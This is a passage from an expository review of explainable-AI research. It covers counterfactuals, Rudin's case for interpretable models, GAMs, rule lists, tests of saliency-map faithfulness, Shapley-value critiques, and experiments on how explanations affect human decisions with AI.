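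In tests on three types of black box, the output of LORE's tree for the person in question matched the black box's in 92.5% of cases from a German credit dataset and 94.2% of cases from COMPAS data. In about one credit case in thirteen, the tree therefore explained a decision that the black box had not made. LORE, too, can suggest unrealistic changes. For one defendant whom the model rated as high risk, it offered the counterfactual "race=Native-American", which might interest an auditor but is not something the defendant can act on.

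### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks counterfactuals have many of the same faults as other post hoc explanations. Her argument against using explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions has five premises:

1. If the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as debts and late payments, an interpretable model is usually about as accurate as a black box.
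2. A post hoc explanation cannot match a black box in every case, so it is sometimes wrong.
3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to make sense of the decision.
4. People find it hard to combine a black box's output with relevant facts that the model did not consider.
5. Complicated systems lead to more human error.

Cynthia Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

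Her example of an incomplete explanation is a heat map of a dog photograph that looks almost the same whether it is meant to show the evidence for "Siberian husky" or for "transverse flute". The map therefore shows which parts of the photograph the network used, but not how it used them. Grad-CAM's separate maps for a dog and a cat suggest that some methods have this fault less than others.

COMPAS illustrates the last two premises. The score does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges must consider it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Calculating the score also requires more than 130 items of information. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their records.

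These are good objections to COMPAS, but they concern secrecy and long questionnaires more than complexity. The company could publish its list of inputs without simplifying its model, and a neural network with five inputs would give clerks few chances to make mistakes. The premises about explanations apply to black boxes more widely, but they are decisive only if the interpretable model is about as accurate, since a patient might reasonably prefer a better diagnosis with an imperfect explanation. Rudin's case therefore depends mainly on her first premise.

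Her theoretical argument for it is based on what she calls the *Rashomon set*, all the models that fit a dataset almost equally well. Very different algorithms often achieve similar accuracy, which suggests that this set is often large. A large and varied set probably includes at least one simple model, although it may be hard to find. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but not proof that one exists in any particular case.

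She also draws on her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretability improved accuracy more, because the team could read the results to find and correct mistakes in the data.

### Generalised additive models and the asthma case

A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

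score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f(M)(x(M))

In an ordinary weighted sum, every extra year of age has the same effect, whereas the curve for age in a GAM can stay flat until 50 and then rise steeply. A person can plot each curve, read off what each input contributed to a prediction and add up the contributions.

*FlagGAM* (2026) traces this kind of model to the statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani in the 1980s. A modern version, the explainable boosting machine, builds its curves from many small decision trees. Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs, which a developer can display as a coloured grid.

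The loan model has one such pair term, the extra 8 points for high debt combined with a late payment. The best additive model without this term is the sum that LIME fits when it weights all eight possible applicants equally. Each of its scores is off by 2 points, but all eight decisions match the lender's. A simpler model can therefore produce wrong scores without making the lender's decisions less accurate.

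The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk came from a project in the mid-1990s. Verma and Gill (2021), summarising the work, give a neural network's AUC as 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A separate program that learned readable rules produced one that rated asthma patients as low risk, and the team realised that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern.

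The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but according to Caruana (2017), they could not know what other bad patterns the rules had missed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have looked safe because doctors treated them aggressively. The team chose logistic regression, in which anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it. They gave up accuracy for safety, so the case does not support Rudin's first premise. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) began from the view that more accurate models are usually harder to understand, and used GAMs to reduce this trade-off.

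The GAM revealed other suspicious patterns. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) reports that a history of chest pain or heart disease also lowered the predicted risk. He adds that sudden jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy rather than biology. He corrected an error in the age curve above 100 by requiring that risk never fall as age rises.

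Whether a curve needs correcting depends on the model's purpose. Caruana considers the original model correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under normal care. A hospital deciding whom to treat needs to know what would happen without that care, and the records cannot show this. A doctor can edit the model so that asthma has no effect or raises the predicted risk, but has to choose the number from medical knowledge, because it would be unethical to measure the effect by withholding treatment from asthma patients.

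### Rule lists and scoring systems

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads in order until one applies. Rudin's example, which the CORELS algorithm learned from the Broward County data, predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else.

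CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS used mathematical shortcuts to find the best one for Broward County in under a minute. A short list can also reproduce all the loan model's decisions: approve anyone without high debt, refuse anyone else with a late payment or short employment, and approve the rest. The list doesn't show how close an applicant came to approval.

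A scoring system assigns whole-number points that a person can add up by hand. Rudin reproduces one with five items that predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds a point if the person is 18 to 24, subtracts one if they are 40 or over, and bases the other points on past arrests. Totals range from −1, a risk of 11.9%, to 4, a risk of 95.3%. Doctors have long designed such systems by hand, but an algorithm can search for the most accurate combination of points.

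### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

DARPA had assumed that more interpretable models are usually less accurate. Rudin reports that a three-rule list using only age, sex and past offences predicts recidivism in Broward County with rates of correct predictions and errors similar to those of COMPAS. This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS. It is weaker evidence that interpretable models can match standard machine learning, because by her account experts designed COMPAS without any standard learning algorithm. She adds, however, that interpretable and standard machine-learning methods are also about equally accurate at this task.

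The lending evidence comes from a 2018 competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead and won a special prize. She reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes.

More recent results include detailed figures. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares models that identify heart disease from survey answers:

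| Model | Type | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | Many combined decision trees | 0.8430 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Neural network | 0.8432 |
| CatBoost | Many combined decision trees | 0.8439 |
| TabICL | Large pretrained model for tables | 0.8440 |

The largest gap is 0.001, well below the 0.005 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The additive model scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

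This is only one medical task, whereas *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) covers 24 datasets. Its new model, in which an input's effect may depend on the values of other inputs, beat a plain additive model on 11 datasets and tied with it on the other 13. An explainable boosting machine with pair terms beat the new model on 11 datasets and lost on one. On tabular data, then, using a separate curve for every input sometimes reduces accuracy, but pair terms can recover much of the loss in a form that people can still inspect.

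### Images and language

Rudin's first premise does not extend easily to images, because individual pixels have no meaning of their own. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage there and proposes building interpretability into the network. In one design from her group, a network that identifies birds compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of its training pictures, such as a sparrow's head or throat, then adds up the weighted similarities to predict the species. Rudin writes that these networks have so far been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. The comparisons are part of the calculation, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar, so a user can see which parts matched but not why.

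Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, acknowledge that large language models have no comparable design. Rudin's proposed rule would not prohibit such models, because it applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well.

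## Tests and proofs that explanations can mislead, 2018 to 2026

Most of Rudin's objections to post hoc explanations were general arguments. From 2018 researchers also tested the methods themselves, and the results weakened confidence in many of them. Testing was difficult because researchers had no known correct explanation to compare the results with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which inputs mattered to a network would not need a method to estimate them. Researchers therefore had to look for indirect signs that an explanation was wrong.

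### Heat maps from random networks

A heat map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the heat maps after each step. The second shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a new network on them. This network can memorise the labels of more than 95% of its training pictures but can only guess at new ones, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

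The tests are meant to catch explanations that look sensible but contain no information about the formula behind a decision. Suppose, in the loan example, a program explained every refusal by listing the bad marks on the applicant's record. For the refused applicant, it would list high debt, a late payment and short employment. It would give the same list if the lender replaced the 10, 6, 12 and 8 in its formula with random numbers.

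The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network and gives sharper pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. In the first test, the maps from both guided methods stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were random.

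After the researchers randomised several blocks of an image network, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but its pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The outline remains because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the picture and the baseline, so features of the picture appear in the map regardless of what the network does.

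Adebayo and colleagues also found that the maps from several methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in a picture without using any model. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, when the map shows only where the edges are. Developers often judged heat maps by eye, which could therefore favour the least informative ones.

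### Objections to the sanity checks

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected that the visual comparison ignored whether each value was positive or negative. Their method passed when the signs were included. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 study that repeated the checks, found that all the tested methods that don't modify gradients responded to random weights.

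Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed some of the failures on the choice of pictures. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to it, and similar maps could both be right. Yona and Greenfeld instead placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and let only the espresso determine the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld accepted the basic requirement but suspected that it was too weak to show which methods are better.

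Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a deeper objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A method that produced pure noise would get an excellent score, because two unrelated patterns of noise do not resemble each other. A ranking based on how much the maps change therefore rewards noisy methods. Several of these researchers had developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the methods being evaluated, but their argument can be checked independently.

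Randomising the upper layers also leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, even when the layers above are random. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs still correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should also have stayed partly the same. They recommend using the check only to test whether an explanation responds to the weights at all.

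The 2023 paper *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* similarly concludes from this debate that no sanity check can settle a method's validity for every task. A map that ignores a network's weights is still useless to a developer looking for errors in that network. But passing the check shows very little, since noise passes too.

### Deleting inputs and retraining

An older test deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. But deletion creates data unlike any the model was trained on. A program cannot leave out the applicant's late payment, so it might replace the 1 that records it with the average for all applicants, say 0.25. If the lender used a neural network trained only on zeros and ones, 0.25 could produce almost any score, and the change in score would not show how much late payments matter. Covering parts of a photograph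 with grey squares causes the same problem.

Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to measure how much accuracy a network loses because altered pictures look unfamiliar to it. Their network identified 76.68% of the unaltered pictures correctly. When they replaced 90% of each picture's pixels, chosen at random, with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop had therefore come from the unfamiliar look of the pictures, since the remaining 10% of pixels still contained most of the information needed.

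They therefore proposed a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR):

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test picture.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger fall means that the method found more of the useful pixels.

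The researchers repeated this for five shares of pixels, three collections of photographs and 18 methods and variants, training five networks each time. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both calculate maps for 15 noisy copies of a picture, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the values, while VarGrad takes their variance. Averaging the values without squaring them, as the original SmoothGrad does, was worse than using one map.

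Retraining takes computing time, and it also means that the test examines a different model from the one that produced the explanations. Suppose the lender's files record the late payment in two places and its model uses only one of them. An accurate explanation would identify that entry, but a model retrained without it could use the other and be just as accurate. ROAR would then count a correct explanation as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that duplicated information is a problem and test several levels of deletion partly for that reason.

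Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another weakness in ROAR. They blurred heat maps before using them to delete pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet in the 2026 version of their paper, one kind of blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74.

The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. On photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half of the pixels, chosen at random, were deleted, and 28% when the deleted pixels formed a single rectangle of the same area, also chosen at random. An earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), had already reported that its own method's maps matched Grad-CAM's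 score after smoothing. A good ROAR score can therefore reflect the shape of the highlighted area as well as the accuracy of the explanation.

### The disagreement problem

People who used several explanation methods had to decide what to do when the results conflicted. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they often encountered such conflicts. The interviewees considered two explanations to disagree if they named different top inputs, ranked the top inputs differently, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the output.

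From these answers the researchers derived six measures. Four of them consider only the top k inputs in each explanation:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k inputs that both explanations name.
- *Rank agreement* counts an input only if it also has the same position in both.
- *Sign agreement* counts it only if both give it the same direction.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same direction.

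The other two compare how the explanations order any chosen set of inputs. *Rank correlation* runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and *pairwise rank agreement* is the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

The loan model's three rankings show how much depends on the measure. Adding each problem alone gives the order S, D, L (short employment, high debt, late payment), Shapley values give D, S, L, and removing each problem alone gives D, L, S. For the top two reasons, and for the order of all three, the results are:

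| Rankings compared | Feature agreement, top two | Rank agreement, top two | Pairwise rank agreement, all three | Rank correlation, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding alone and Shapley | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0.5 |
| Shapley and removing alone | 50% | 50% | 67% | 0.5 |
| Adding alone and removing alone | 50% | 0% | 33% | −0.5 |

All the numbers behind the rankings are negative, so the two measures that consider direction add no information here. Adding alone and Shapley agree completely if the lender's letter names two reasons in no particular order, but not at all if it names the most important reason first. A letter that named all three reasons without ranking them would show none of the disagreements.

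Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients. They used COMPAS criminal records, German credit records, news articles and photographs. The methods often disagreed, although some closely related pairs gave similar results. They disagreed more on the news articles, where each word counts as an input, than on the criminal and credit records. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed fairly well about which patches mattered, while the gradient-based methods agreed much less about individual pixels.

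In an online survey, Krishna and colleagues then showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. Many used rules of thumb, such as preferring SHAP for tabular data or trusting the method with the better-known theory, and some did not know how to choose. The survey was too small to show how common each rule is, but none of them tests whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A disagreement also does not prove that either explanation is wrong, as the loan model's rankings show.

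### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some questions are beyond a whole class of methods. Their main result has three assumptions:

1. The method is *complete*, so its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline or average output.
2. The method is *linear*, so the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions.
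3. The model may be any member of a rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two. Suppose someone wants to use their attributions to find out how the model behaves close to the applicant's record, for instance whether a little less debt would raise or lower her score. The theorem concerns any rule for reading the answer off the attributions. In the worst case, such a rule does no better than random guessing:

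sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its chance of ruling out the behaviour when it is absent. The two add up to 1 if the rule is a coin toss.

To see why, suppose the loan model's score depends on a single continuous input, the ratio of debt to income. Two models both give 80 to someone without debt and 66 to an applicant with a ratio of 50%. In model A, the score falls steadily as the ratio rises. In model B, it falls to 60 at a ratio of 40% and then climbs back to 66 at 50%. Completeness requires an attribution of −14 in both cases. Yet reducing the applicant's debt slightly would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B.

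The problem remains when a model has more inputs. A curve that depends only on debt, and equals zero at both the baseline and the applicant's own ratio, can be added to any larger model without changing the attributions from integrated gradients or from SHAP with a single baseline. This is true even if the curve rises or falls steeply between those points or just beyond her ratio. Bilodeau and colleagues extend their argument to finding irrelevant patterns that a model relies on and to telling people how to obtain a better decision.

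The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that attributions are usually misleading. If a lender is known to use a plain weighted sum, a negative attribution for an above-average debt shows that more debt lowers the score. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete but measures exactly how the output responds to a small change. SHAP can still divide the gap between two scores among the inputs. Running the model again with slightly less debt answers the applicant's question more directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, because running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task can do better than many complicated attribution methods.

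### Objections to Shapley values

João Marques-Silva, a computer scientist who uses formal logic to explain models, objects to Shapley values even when the model is fully known and the calculation is exact. He starts from *sufficient reasons*, the smallest sets of input values that guarantee a decision whatever the other inputs are. An input is relevant if it appears in at least one such set. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva gave examples of small models in which an irrelevant input has a nonzero Shapley value, or a relevant input has a value of zero. A user who ranked the inputs by these values could put an irrelevant one above a relevant one.

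The loan model contains a mild case. Take a second applicant with high debt and a late payment but long employment. She scores 56, and the lender refuses her. High debt and a late payment are enough for refusal whatever her employment, so employment is irrelevant in Marques-Silva's sense. Now count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and assume that each of the three problems independently affects half of all applicants. The average outcome is 0.375, and the Shapley values that account for the rest are:

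- High debt: +0.417
- Late payment: +0.292
- Employment: −0.083

They add up to 0.625, as they should, but employment gets a value although it could not have changed the decision.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that −0.083 averages the effect of knowing about employment over different states of knowledge, whereas a sufficient reason holds the applicant's actual record fixed. For example, if the lender knew nothing else about her, learning that she had long employment would lower her chance of refusal from 37.5% to 25%. Comparing her with the reference applicant instead of the average would also give employment a value of zero, because the two do not differ on it. Even so, someone who read the list as the reasons for her refusal would be misled about employment.

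Marques-Silva's group has also explored replacing the quantity that Shapley's formula divides. One option is to give a set of facts the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. The second applicant's high debt and late payment then get one half each, and her employment gets zero. Small constructed examples show that misleading values are possible, but they don't show how often such values occur in the models that lenders use.

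Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values, calculated by comparison with an approved reference applicant, to choose the principal reasons given in letters to refused applicants. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, support comparing the refused applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, since the letter should explain where she fell short. The bank's illustration instead used a much more favourable profile.

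They are less convinced by how the method treats combinations of factors. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 units to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the 4 units equally, giving each factor 2, so a letter with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the combination would remove all 4 units. If the record of her credit use were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. The loan model has the same problem. Its Shapley ranking puts the late payment last, although deleting it would gain the refused applicant 14 points, 2 more than longer employment would.

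Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone does not always work either. If a lender deducts points when either of two problems is present, an applicant with both gains nothing by correcting one, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no general replacement.

### Faithfulness tests that conflict

A developer who wants to choose between conflicting explanations can measure their faithfulness, but the measures conflict too. Shanklin and colleagues examine three that are widely used:

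- *Infidelity* treats the attributions as predictions. It changes the inputs, compares the predicted change in the output with the actual change, and averages the squared errors.
- *Comprehensiveness* deletes the most important inputs and measures how far the model's score falls.
- *Sufficiency* keeps only those inputs and measures how much of the score is lost.

They constructed a model with four inputs and three explanations of the same output, and each measure ranked a different explanation first. The loan model is enough to produce a conflict. The refused applicant lost 36 points in total. The table treats this deduction as the output to be explained, names the top two reasons from each list, and calculates infidelity by removing one problem at a time:

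| List | Top two reasons | Infidelity (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding each problem alone | Short employment, high debt | 42.7 | 30 | 14 |
| Shapley values | High debt, short employment | 10.7 | 30 | 14 |
| Removing each problem alone | High debt, late payment | 0 | 24 | 12 |

Removing high debt and short employment would eliminate 30 of the 36 points, the most of any pair. But high debt and a late payment by themselves account for 24 points, also the most of any pair. So the last list is the best on two measures and the worst on the third. Even the infidelity result depends on which changes are tested. If the test removed all three problems at once, the Shapley values would predict the change exactly and the last list would be wrong by 8 points.

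Tests of real networks conflict in the same way. Guided backpropagation fails the original sanity checks, passes the version by Yona and Greenfeld, and does no better than chance after retraining. But Binder and colleagues found that it clearly beat integrated gradients and the plain gradient in a test that replaced the highest-ranked parts of a picture with blurred copies. Their own method, LRP, also did well in that test.

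Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. Stefanowski (2026) reports in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that many of the measures used to evaluate them conflict or even contradict one another. For example, the smallest change that would reverse a decision may describe a person unlike anyone in the data. New methods tend to do well on the measures that their designers built into them. Stefanowski's group generates counterfactuals with several methods, discards any that another matches or beats on every measure, and picks the one closest to an ideal score on all of them. This makes the compromise explicit, but someone still has to choose the measures.

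Shanklin and colleagues think the conflicts arise because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. When a lender gives "high debt and a late payment" as its explanation, it can mean that the score would improve most without these two problems, or that these two are enough to explain most of the deduction. Until the lender specifies which it means, no measurement can establish whether the explanation is accurate. They propose choosing the meaning for each use, based on the form of the explanation, what the law requires it to disclose and what the recipient needs it for. This gives auditors a reason to prefer one test to another, but in their own lending example it settles which reference applicant to use and not how to treat combinations of factors. Providers can therefore still select explanations that are hard to contest, and a developer can even design a system to produce reassuring explanations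 that misrepresent how it reaches its decisions.

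## Experiments on people who decide with explanations, 2019 to 2026

An accurate explanation of a model may not improve anyone's decisions. A loan officer given accurate reasons for a score of 44 might ignore them, misread them, or accept the score just because it came with reasons. Other researchers have given more detail than DARPA's summary on how accurately people decide with an AI system's help and how often they catch its mistakes.

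### Two measures of success

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) calls performance *complementary* when a person and an AI system together are more accurate than either is alone. Otherwise, an organisation that cares only about accuracy should leave the decision to whichever is more accurate alone.

Researchers also measure overreliance, usually as the share of the system's wrong outputs that a person accepts. Overall accuracy can hide it. If the lender's model is right 90% of the time and the loan officer always follows it, she is also right 90% of the time, but her overreliance is 100% and she contributes nothing. The opposite error, rejecting outputs that are right, is *underreliance*. An explanation that made her suspicious of every score would reduce her overreliance but increase her underreliance.

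Bansal and colleagues looked again at earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help. In each case the AI was more accurate than the people it advised:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting someone's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutritional content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

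People did better with help than without it, but they would have done better still by copying the AI's answer every time.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone. They did better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where it outperformed people. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore bad advice about it.

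*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, puts the average shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations. The agents find the studies and extract the numbers with little human involvement, so the estimate depends on how well they do this. Neither average isolates the effect of explanations. Measuring that effect requires an experiment comparing the same AI with and without explanations, as DARPA's template did.

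### Explanations that made wrong answers more convincing

Bansal and colleagues ran such an experiment on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. Of the 1,626 online workers they recruited, those who passed a short test did one of three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive, doing the same for 50 book reviews, or answering 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Workers earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% of the reviews right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

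Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either a set of highlighted words that LIME had identified as influential or a phrase that one of the researchers had chosen. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for the AI's answer.

When people saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, they judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly. The AI alone got 84% and unassisted people got 82%, so this was complementary performance. When people also saw LIME's highlights, they got 88%, which was not a significant difference. In the other two tasks, people and AI together also beat either alone, and explanations again made no significant difference. Even phrases that a researcher chose were no better than LIME's highlights.

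The averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanation gave them a reason to agree in both cases. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned the right answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suspect that these obvious mistakes taught participants to be careful.

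The researchers also tried showing evidence for the second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was below its median. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their final accuracy did not improve, since doubting the AI more helps only when its answer is wrong.

### A readable formula and a strange apartment

Rudin's alternative to post hoc explanation is a model that people can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final conference version 2021) tested whether reading the model helps, in four experiments with 3,800 online workers. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a weighted sum of either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. The weights were either visible or hidden. Participants saw the same prices either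 way, so only the presentation could explain differences in their behaviour.

In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-input formula were the best at predicting its output. Yet they followed its prices no more closely than people who had the eight-input formula with hidden weights. For ordinary apartments, following the formula more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because its estimates were better than theirs.

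The researchers then tested whether people would notice a serious mistake. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its price by $700,000. People who could see the formula's weights corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result, so unfamiliarity with New York prices was not the cause.

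In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they had seen the formula, and could revise their estimates afterwards. This allowed the researchers to calculate the *weight of advice*:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |formula's price − first estimate|

Someone who first says $1.0 million, sees a predicted price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the readable two-input formula and the hidden eight-input one. This time, people who saw the formula's weights were no worse at correcting the mistake than people who did not.

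Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. People occupied with a display of weights and sums may not notice that the apartment is odd, whereas people who have already priced it have had to look at it. In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, participants who could see the weights again made smaller corrections to the price. With the warning, participants made larger corrections, and whether they could see the weights no longer mattered. This fits the theory, but it shows only that people can overcome the effect once someone has pointed out the problem.

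These results come from one formula and people with no special training. Visible weights can still be useful, since the researchers designed the strange apartment by reading them and noticing how much the formula added to the price for a bathroom. A readable model helped people who were looking for faults and had the time, as a developer or an auditor would.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals might be harder to mislead than online workers. In a study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with AI estimates, three from a normal model and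 three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over.

About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The models changed this as follows:

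| What the clinician saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Normal model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

According to Malcom and Smith, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Although clinicians could see this evidence of bias, the heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models. That difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with effects ranging from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps may have helped a little, but they fell far short of protecting clinicians from a biased model.

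Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. In this case, a doctor who saw highlighted bone had to work out that the model was responding to age, and then that this was a reason to discount its estimate. Snow behind a husky or a copyright tag on a horse picture is much easier to interpret.

The same pattern appears with good models. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, so nearly all the benefit came from the prediction.

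Some studies have reported better results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the AI's advice was correct in every case. Anything that made participants more willing to accept advice would have raised their accuracy, including an explanation that would have made them just as willing to accept wrong advice.

### Few tests on people, and weak comparisons

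Most research on explanation methods does not involve users. Stefanowski cites a review in which 97% of the works examined contained the claim that explanations serve users, but most did not include a user study to test it. In another review he cites, only 5% of 381 papers focused explicitly on evaluating explanation methods in depth, and that figure includes evaluations without people. Quality is also a problem, as the review of medical imaging rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

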